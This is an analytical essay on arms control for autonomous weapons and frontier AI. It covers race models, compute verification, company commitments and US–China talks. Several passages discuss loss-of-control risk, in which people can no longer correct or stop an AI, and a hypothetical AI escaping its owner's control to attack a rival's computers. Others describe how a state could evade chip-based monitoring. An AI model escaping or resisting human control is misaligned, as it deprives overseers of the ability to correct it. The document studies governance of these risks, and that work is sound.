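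Ukraine's experience supports the point about timing, since an army that now depends on last-mile guidance would find it very hard to give that guidance up. But a ban written early can miss weapons that become important later. The diplomats of 1899 banned gas in shells and did not think of canisters, and a protocol written in 2016 would probably have missed the cheap drones that now matter most.

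### A forecast from 2016

In *Autonomous weapons*, Sean Watts (2016) applied his six criteria to these weapons and found signs of both tolerance and resistance to regulation. He concluded that resistance was stronger, mainly because nobody knew how effective the weapons would be. He thought states were unlikely to accept either a preemptive ban or a widely ratified, specific regulation in the immediate future.

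His forecast was correct, and it held for longer than he claimed. No treaty on autonomous weapons existed by the end of 2026, and the document that the experts are writing may not be binding. But the forecast is a weak test of his theory. Arms control agreements are rare and the convention requires consensus, so someone with no theory could have made the same prediction.

In 2016, governments were reluctant to give up the option of autonomous weapons because they were uncertain how effective these would be. The war in Ukraine has since removed much of that uncertainty by showing that some autonomy is very effective. By his criteria, this evidence and wider deployment should both have increased resistance to restrictions. Yet support for a treaty has also grown. The October resolution received 163 votes, up from 156 for the previous year's. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now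 support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that the number of governments ready to negotiate on the experts' text rose from 42 in September 2025 to more than 70 a year later.

Because Watts did not weight his criteria, they are consistent with both trends. A treaty written by supporters outside the convention would test the criteria better. Watts would presumably expect the main drone producers to stay out, as the main users of cluster munitions did in 2008.

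### A supplier that refused

Armies buy much of their AI from private companies, so a supplier could in principle impose a limit that governments will not accept. In mid-2025 the US Defense Department signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with the American AI companies Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic's terms barred the military from using its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or to run fully autonomous weapons.

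In early 2026 the department insisted on being able to use Anthropic's model for any lawful purpose, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until February 27 to agree. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused in a public statement on February 26. He wrote that autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defense, but that current AI models were not reliable enough to run them without human oversight.

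When the deadline passed, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the military six months to replace them. Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a "supply-chain risk", a label meant to keep untrustworthy suppliers out of defense work. Anthropic sued in March, and on March 26 Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, temporarily blocked the measures after finding that the government had probably retaliated against the company for its public stance. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a second designation, made under a different law, while it considered Anthropic's challenge.

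Rivals took the work. OpenAI announced an agreement covering the department's classified networks within hours of the deadline, and xAI had already accepted the "any lawful use" terms. This outcome follows from Alexander's argument, because a buyer needs only one willing supplier. If each of the four companies decided independently and had an even chance of refusing, all four would refuse only one time in sixteen.

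OpenAI said its agreement also contained limits. The published wording forbids using its AI to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or department policy requires human control, so the limit depends on rules that the government can change. The Pentagon's main directive on autonomous weapons, last revised in 2023, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but does not ban them. After public criticism, OpenAI added stronger wording about the surveillance of Americans, which suggests that concern for reputation can influence suppliers even when competition pushes them to accept fewer limits.

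The dispute mattered less for battlefield drones than the headlines implied. Claude runs in large data centers, so a drone whose communications are jammed could not reach it. Software that recognizes a truck from the air can run on a cheap onboard computer, and many programmers can write it. A company's refusal could have more effect on systems that plan attacks or coordinate many drones from a headquarters, because only a few companies make the most capable models. The competition among those companies to build better models is a separate problem.

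### Which narrower limits someone could check

Lamberth and Scharre suggest three ways to verify a ban on particular military uses of AI: intrusive inspections, limits on features outsiders can see (such as a weapon's size or payload), and controls on computing hardware. Hardware controls would do little about small drones, since an ordinary commercial chip can guide one.

A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would be simple, and armies could still automate attacks on missiles, radars, ships and perhaps tanks. The rule "no machine may choose a person as its target" would also give enemies the kind of obvious stopping place that Schelling described, whereas "human control" can mean many things. ThePrint reports that a draft discussed in March 2026 called for "context appropriate human judgment and control", which armies with very different practices could all claim to provide.

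Nobody could verify this ban by inspecting drones in storage, because a piloted drone can carry the same small explosive charge. Investigators would have a better chance after an attack, when they might recover an intact computer and find software that recognizes human figures, much as laboratories found tear gas in the grenades from Mariivka. But an army could encrypt the software or program the drone to erase it, and a drone could also use software that recognizes people to avoid them. Armies would also give up more under the ban than they would have ten years ago, since those fighting in Ukraine now often use drones to hunt individual soldiers.

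The ICRC's other proposal, a ban on unpredictable weapons, would be harder still to check from outside. Predictability depends on how thoroughly a state has tested a weapon and where it plans to use it. States could exchange their testing procedures without revealing results, but each would have to trust that the others had followed them. Limits on where a weapon operates are somewhat easier to monitor. If a country promised to use autonomous guns only on ships and at fixed bases, one patrolling a street would be a visible breach.

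Nuclear weapons are the clearest candidate for a limit that needs little checking. The United States, Britain and France said in 2022 that humans would keep control of any decision to use them, and President Biden and President Xi agreed on the same principle in November 2024. Inspectors could hardly confirm such a promise. The transparency–security trade-off is about as severe here as it can get, because no government would let foreigners examine the system that transmits its launch orders.

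But a government gains much less by breaking this promise than by breaking a ban on autonomous drones, because a software error could start a war that destroys its own country. Its preferences are closer to a stag hunt than a prisoner's dilemma, unless it fears that a surprise attack would kill its leaders before they could respond. The Soviet government feared this in the 1980s and built a system called Perimeter to ensure that its missiles would still launch. The designers considered making it fully automatic but left the final step to a few officers in a bunker.

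## Whether rivals can agree to slow frontier AI

A launch system that fired by mistake would endanger the country that built it as well as the enemy. Some researchers fear that frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, could also harm both its makers and their rivals. They worry about loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop a system more capable than they are. Gas and submarines, by contrast, mainly threatened the other side.

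If governments believed they shared the danger, they might hold back without anyone forcing them to. Skeptics answer that a shared danger changes little if each government would rather take the risk itself than let a rival take it. Whether the skeptics are right depends on how governments weigh the danger against the potential gains, and on whether they could detect cheating in time.

### A race model from 2016

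Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published an early model of this problem, *Racing to the Precipice*, in 2016. In the model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of care from 0 to 1. Care slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its care, and the highest score wins. The probability that the winner's AI causes no disaster equals the winner's level of care.

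How much the teams mind losing also matters. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on the model, explains that Armstrong and his colleagues called this "enmity" and measured it from 0 to 1. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 minus the enmity if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, so at an enmity of 1 a team considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

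Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is ahead by 0.3, and enmity is at its maximum of 1. If the leader takes more care than 0.3, the follower can win by taking very little, and it has nothing to lose by trying. The leader can therefore set its care level no higher than 0.3, which leaves a 70 percent chance of disaster. If enmity were 0.5, the leader could raise its care level to 0.6.

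More competitors and more information both make a disaster more likely. The table shows the average chance of disaster at full enmity when each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

| Number of teams | Nobody knows any team's capability | Everybody knows every team's capability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% |

With more teams, the leader is more likely to have a close rival. Information about the teams' relative positions does harm because teams that know they are close cut their precautions almost to nothing, while teams without that information take moderate precautions.

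In this model, a disaster is no worse than losing for a team with full enmity towards its rivals, so that team has little reason for caution. The teams also choose only once, so none can respond when another speeds up. Later models change both assumptions.

### When a pause serves a state's own interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a race in which disaster can be worse than defeat. Two states each decide whether to pause or to race toward superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms people at nearly all economically relevant work. A safe win is worth 1, and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. C is the harm each state suffers if either loses control of its AI. A racing state that wins has a 15 percent chance of losing control. A pausing state avoids that risk but makes a racing rival more likely to win.

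How much more likely depends on σ, the uncertainty about what it would take to build superintelligence. For two equally capable states, let B = 0.15/σ. A state prefers to pause alongside a pausing rival if

C ≥ (W/0.15) × (1 − exp(−B))/2 − 1

and prefers to pause even against a racing rival if

C ≥ (0.85W/0.15) × (exp(B) − 1)/2 − 1

| Winner's advantage (W) | Uncertainty (σ) | C needed to pause if the rival pauses | C needed to pause even if the rival races |
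|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.59 | 8.86 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.76 | 2.16 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.23 | 1.22 |

In the middle row, both states race if they think the harm from losing control would be less than 0.76 times the value of a safe win. If they think it would be more than 2.16 times that value, both pause whatever the other does. Between those thresholds they are in a stag hunt, where each will pause only if it trusts the other to pause too. A pause is easier when the prize is smaller or when there is more doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence at all.

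Unequal states can get stuck in a fourth situation, in which the leader pauses and the laggard races. Suppose W is 1, σ is 0.2, and the leader would have an 80 percent chance of winning if both made the same choice. If C is 1, the leader pauses regardless, because it expects to win anyway and would rather win safely. The laggard races, and would keep racing until C reached about 1.8. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a similar tendency.

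Roussel and colleagues assume the 15 percent figure. They defend it with surveys in which 38 to 51 percent of AI researchers gave at least a 10 percent chance to extremely bad outcomes, but note that median forecasts of extinction are often around 5 percent. At 5 percent, the thresholds in the middle row would be 1.21 and 1.70, so states would have to fear catastrophe more before they could agree to pause.

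A larger problem is that, in the model, someone still wins when both states pause, with the same odds as before and no chance of disaster. The model therefore compares a dangerous race with a perfectly safe one. A real moratorium might keep the prize from everyone for decades, and a government that expected this would find pausing less attractive. The model also doesn't require either state to check on the other, though Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that the lack of ways to verify an agreement could prevent one even if both states wanted it.

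Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI. They note that 64 percent of Americans say nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable, and that 28 countries signed a declaration on the risks at a British summit in 2023. But the people who decide must themselves believe that C is high. The team also cites President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, which President Trump revoked on his first day back in office in January 2025. Two members of the team belong to the Future of Life Institute, which in October 2025 organized a call to prohibit superintelligence.

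### Firms that can respond to each other

The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model two competing firms that develop AI and can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate. Once the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, its AI could cause a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits, and the risk grows as the firm gets further ahead.

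Suppose that two firms' profits each grow by 10 percent a year if both race and 5 percent if both keep pace with safety research. Racing adds 5 percentage points of growth, so both would do better to hold back if racing carried a constant risk of disaster above about 5 percent a year. But a firm that races alone also takes business from its rival, so it gains more than 5 points. It may still hold back if it knows its rival will race to catch up, leaving neither with a lead and both in more danger.

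Fudenberg and Koh find that when the risk is low, the firms can only race. When it is high, only pacing can last. In between, either can happen, depending on what each firm expects of the other. Faster safety research and more patient firms favor pacing. But even if safety research moved almost as fast as AI itself, two firms might still race if each expected the other to.

Information helps here because these firms can respond to what they see, whereas in the 2016 model it did harm. If a company keeps new capabilities hidden for a while before release, it can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, which makes cheating more tempting. Both results can hold in the real world. A government that learns a rival is close may cut corners out of fear, but if it can watch that rival continuously, the two may be able to slow down together.

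The players are companies that care only about profit. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China, and that firms would find pacing easier if they cared about the harm to everyone else. A government should care about that harm, but it may also value military superiority in ways that a profit function leaves out.

### Why a pause becomes harder to police

Even two governments that both want a pause need time to react if one cheats. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, calculates how that time would change during a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. At first, the follower gets 81 percent of its progress by learning from the leader and the rest from its own research, but it has less to learn as the gap closes. If the leader stopped, the follower would therefore need about 12 months to catch up, twice its original lag.

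During the pause, both countries stop making their AI more capable, so the visible gap between them stays the same. But they keep adding chips, which they use for customers and safety research. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that research speed grows with the square root of computing power, so four times as many chips make research twice as fast. A secret program that starts later therefore takes less time to close the same gap. The follower needs 12 months to catch up if it starts cheating on the first day, 8.6 months if it starts after a year and 5.7 months if it starts after two.

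Monitoring has to detect cheating within that shrinking period. In Gan's example, keeping the pause is worth 2.5 to each country, an open race 1, and an undetected breakout 3.2. If the other side discovers the breakout in time, both countries go back to racing. If the probability of discovery is p, cheating is worth 3.2 − 2.2p on average, which is less than the value of keeping the pause when p is at least 0.32.

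Keeping the pause is worth 1.5 more than racing, so neither country will spend more than 1.5 on monitoring. Monitoring with a 32 percent chance of discovery within 12 months costs each country 0.86. Achieving the same chance within 5.7 months costs 1.80, because inspectors must find evidence about twice as fast. The cost reaches 1.5 when the catch-up time has fallen to 6.9 months, 18.9 months into the pause.

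| Change to the example | Last month in which an agreement is supportable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research, and inspectors verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8, where the calculation stops applying |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Each country needs two months to restart its program | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
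| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |

Matched safety research helps by making the pause safer, so each country has more to lose by ending it and is willing to give up more to protect it. By 31.8 months into Gan's 36-month pause, the follower would need longer to catch up than the pause has left to run. This does not mean that cooperation would fail then.

A 32 percent chance of discovery is enough to make cheating unprofitable on average, but 68 percent of breakouts would still succeed, and few governments would stake their security on those odds. To improve them, governments would have to pay for more monitoring, and the agreement would end sooner.

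### Chosen numbers and a missing cost

Gan chose the payoffs, the cost of monitoring and the growth rate of computing power. A scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is the source of the six-month lag, the 12-month catch-up time and a 75 percent chance of catastrophe if one country develops AI at full speed. Gan also assumes that the follower would have 12 months to respond to a breakout by the leader. The months in the table therefore illustrate the argument rather than predict how long a treaty would last. The direction of the result is more reliable, because the time to respond shrinks in every version Gan tests where the follower has any time at the start.

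The calculation also assumes that being overtaken is decisive. In the same simulation, a leader that waited the full three years while the follower cheated would fall behind, but would still be the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The calculation therefore depends on even a temporary lead being valuable, for example because a country could use it to launch a devastating cyberattack.

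An agreement to pause can fail when a race is very dangerous, and also when it is less so. The example assumes a 10 percent chance of catastrophe if both countries pause and 40 percent if both race. In the full simulation, these chances are 2.3 and 80 percent. At those odds, a leader that caught the follower cheating would rather keep waiting than join a race that would probably end in catastrophe. The follower would know this, so no amount of monitoring could deter it. After 6.1 months, safety research would have reduced the danger enough to make the leader's threat to race believable, but the agreement could last only until month 10.4. In a milder version, where a race carries a 28 percent risk, the countries gain so little from pausing that they would stop paying for monitoring almost at once.

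A shared danger gives governments a reason to sign an agreement, but it can also make them unwilling to punish a violation, so it does not always make restraint easier. Roussel and colleagues miss this effect because the states in their model choose only once.

Gan's model counts only the resources that monitoring uses and, as Gan acknowledges, leaves out the risk to the inspected state's security. Coe and Vaynman consider that risk the main obstacle to arms control. A government might refuse even free inspections if inspectors could learn how to steal its best AI model or where to bomb its data centers. Leaving out this risk makes an agreement look easier to reach than it would be.

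### Counting chips and checking their work

An agreement to slow frontier AI needs something rivals can count, and computing power is the best candidate. Frontier models train on huge numbers of specialized chips that few companies can make. The data centers that house these chips use as much electricity as a city, so the largest are hard to hide from satellites. A model's software is easier to hide because it can fit on a few hard drives.

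Gan describes the AI Futures Project's "Plan A", in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause frontier development in 2035 and restart in 2040. Each country would declare its computing power, and inspectors would count chips and audit data centers. Training would take place only in audited clusters, and both countries would make their research transparent.

Counting chips does not show what they are used for. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a fingerprint of the model they are training. The chips' owner would record the training run, and inspectors would rerun parts of it to see whether the fingerprints matched.

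A chip could also help prove where it is by answering a signal from a computer at a known location. Light travels about 300 kilometers in a thousandth of a second, so a chip that answers within that time can be at most 150 kilometers away. This would make it harder to move chips secretly from a declared data center to a hidden one, but only for chips that have this feature.

Inspectors would have to find nearly all the chips. If research speed grows with the square root of computing power, as Gan assumes, a country that hid a tenth of the computing power it had used for research could still advance at about 32 percent of its former pace. Better methods also let researchers do the same work with fewer chips, so a hidden cluster that was harmless in the first year of a pause might no longer be harmless by the third.

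In Vaynman and Volpe's terms, a large data center is easy to recognize, but the work inside it is hard to distinguish because the same chips can be used to train a forbidden model, study safety or answer customers' questions. Integration is also high, since businesses and armed forces rent space in the same buildings. An inspector with full access might see military work, customers' data and the model itself.

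Negotiators could try to copy the scanner at the Soviet missile factory, which took one measurement without revealing anything else. Training a large model usually requires much more traffic between chips than serving customers does, so a device that measured only that traffic could reveal a banned training run without exposing the model. But a cheater might find ways to train with less traffic, and each government would have to trust that the device did nothing else.

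### The case for racing

Many people who favor racing accept that AI is dangerous. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that it would be disastrous for an authoritarian government to get it first. On this view, racing now could also give a country enough of a lead to slow down when the work became most dangerous, which it could not do if a rival were close behind.

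Others doubt that China would stop. Roussel and colleagues quote James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, who responded to the 2025 call for a prohibition. He pointed out that the head of the Chinese company Alibaba had just announced a roadmap toward superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. An American ban, he wrote, would "delay innovation, empower bureaucracies, and hand an enormous advantage to China". Some critics add that government limits would mainly protect the leading companies from new competitors. During a delay, people would also die of diseases that a more capable AI might have helped to cure.

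Gan's simulation partly supports Aschenbrenner. If both countries race at full speed, the chance of catastrophe is 80 percent. If the leader alone stops for 12 months and works on safety, the chance falls to 29 percent, almost as low as the 27 percent from a mutual pause of the same length. But these figures assume that the first country to finish can remove the danger from the other's AI. If it cannot, the leader's pause lowers the risk only from 99 to 94 percent.

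The case for racing also depends on the leader stopping when the time comes. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed unacceptable. A government that had spent years telling voters that second place meant defeat would find it hard to give up part of its lead. The case for racing is therefore a strong argument against one country stopping alone for years, but a weaker one against a mutual pause that both sides could check.

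### What companies have promised

Anthropic offers the clearest test of whether one company will hold back while others continue. In its 2023 safety policy, it promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. It dropped that unilateral commitment in February 2026. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that stopping while competitors went ahead would not help anyone. The company argued that if only careful developers paused, the least careful ones could end up in the lead, making the world less safe. It replaced the promise with regular public risk reports and separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do.

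The company is making Alexander's argument here, and the models partly support it. But a promise that lapses when rivals press ahead restrains a company least when the race is most dangerous. In November 2026, signatories to a statement organized by the Center for AI Safety called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers cited the February decision, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026).

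Anthropic's Dario Amodei has since asked for joint restraint. Fudenberg and Koh report that he called in September 2026 for "pacing the frontier", or slowing AI development so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter urging the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools that pacing would need. The executives may have stag-hunt preferences, meaning that each would slow down if the others did. But a company gives up nothing by supporting a limit that does not yet exist, so their statements are weak evidence of what they would do under one.

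The agreement that followed, which six AI companies signed with President Trump on September 29, covered internal controls, audits and board oversight but did not set a pace for AI development. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

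Companies under one government could ask it to enforce a common limit, but rival states have no shared government to ask. An American limit would leave Chinese companies free to continue, so the two governments would have to reach their own agreement.

### Chip controls

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. These controls impose restraint on China without its consent, and their supporters hope they will preserve the American lead. Chinese companies could still use such chips in data centers in other countries. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires a license for chips in overseas data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

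In Gan's calculations, halving the growth of the follower's research capacity would add 1.3 months to its catch-up time, while halving the rate at which it learns from the leader would add 2.9 months. This suggests that guarding research secrets could delay the follower as much as guarding chips. It does not show that chip controls are the worse policy, because the two changes are not equally difficult.

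An American lead in chips could make an agreement easier to enforce, because China, with fewer chips, would need longer to gain an advantage by breaking it. The lead could also make an agreement harder to reach, because China's government has little reason to accept a pause that preserves its disadvantage, and American officials could not use export records to trace chips that China made itself. Japan was in a similar position under the interwar naval treaties. It accepted a smaller fleet when it could not win a race, and later resented the ratio.

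### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The American and Chinese governments agreed in May 2026 to hold new talks on AI safety. During President Xi's visit to the United States in September, they set up a regular dialogue and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). Lim and Kok's *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026) describes mistrust and American accusations of AI theft as obstacles, but reports that experts saw room for cooperation on shared weaknesses such as cybersecurity.

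Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 10 that the United States and China also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. But Trump had said in September he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). The dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

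At the Shenzhen summit on November 19, Xi called for the United States and China to coordinate on AI safety, while Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Bessent said afterward that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). "Involved" could mean that a person approves every strike or merely switches on a system, so both armies can probably keep their current systems. The new chip rule took effect on the day the presidents met, and disputes over chips and export controls remained unsettled (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

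An incident channel could still be useful. If an AI system escaped its owner's control and attacked computers in a rival country, a quick warning might keep that country from mistaking the accident for an act of war. Reporting accidents honestly also gives a rival some evidence that the reporting government takes the danger seriously, which would matter in a stag hunt.

But even modest talks face the transparency–security trade-off. In the interview *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former American officials recommend the talks partly because they could give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials can read the same interview, which gives them a reason to reveal less.

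Britain wants to bring in more countries. On November 30, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said he would use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on keeping humans in control of AI. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026), the compact would cover human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. Governments could accept these terms more easily than a pause because none of them limits computing power or model capability. Independent checks would be the hardest to negotiate, since governments would have to decide who does the checking and what the checkers may see.
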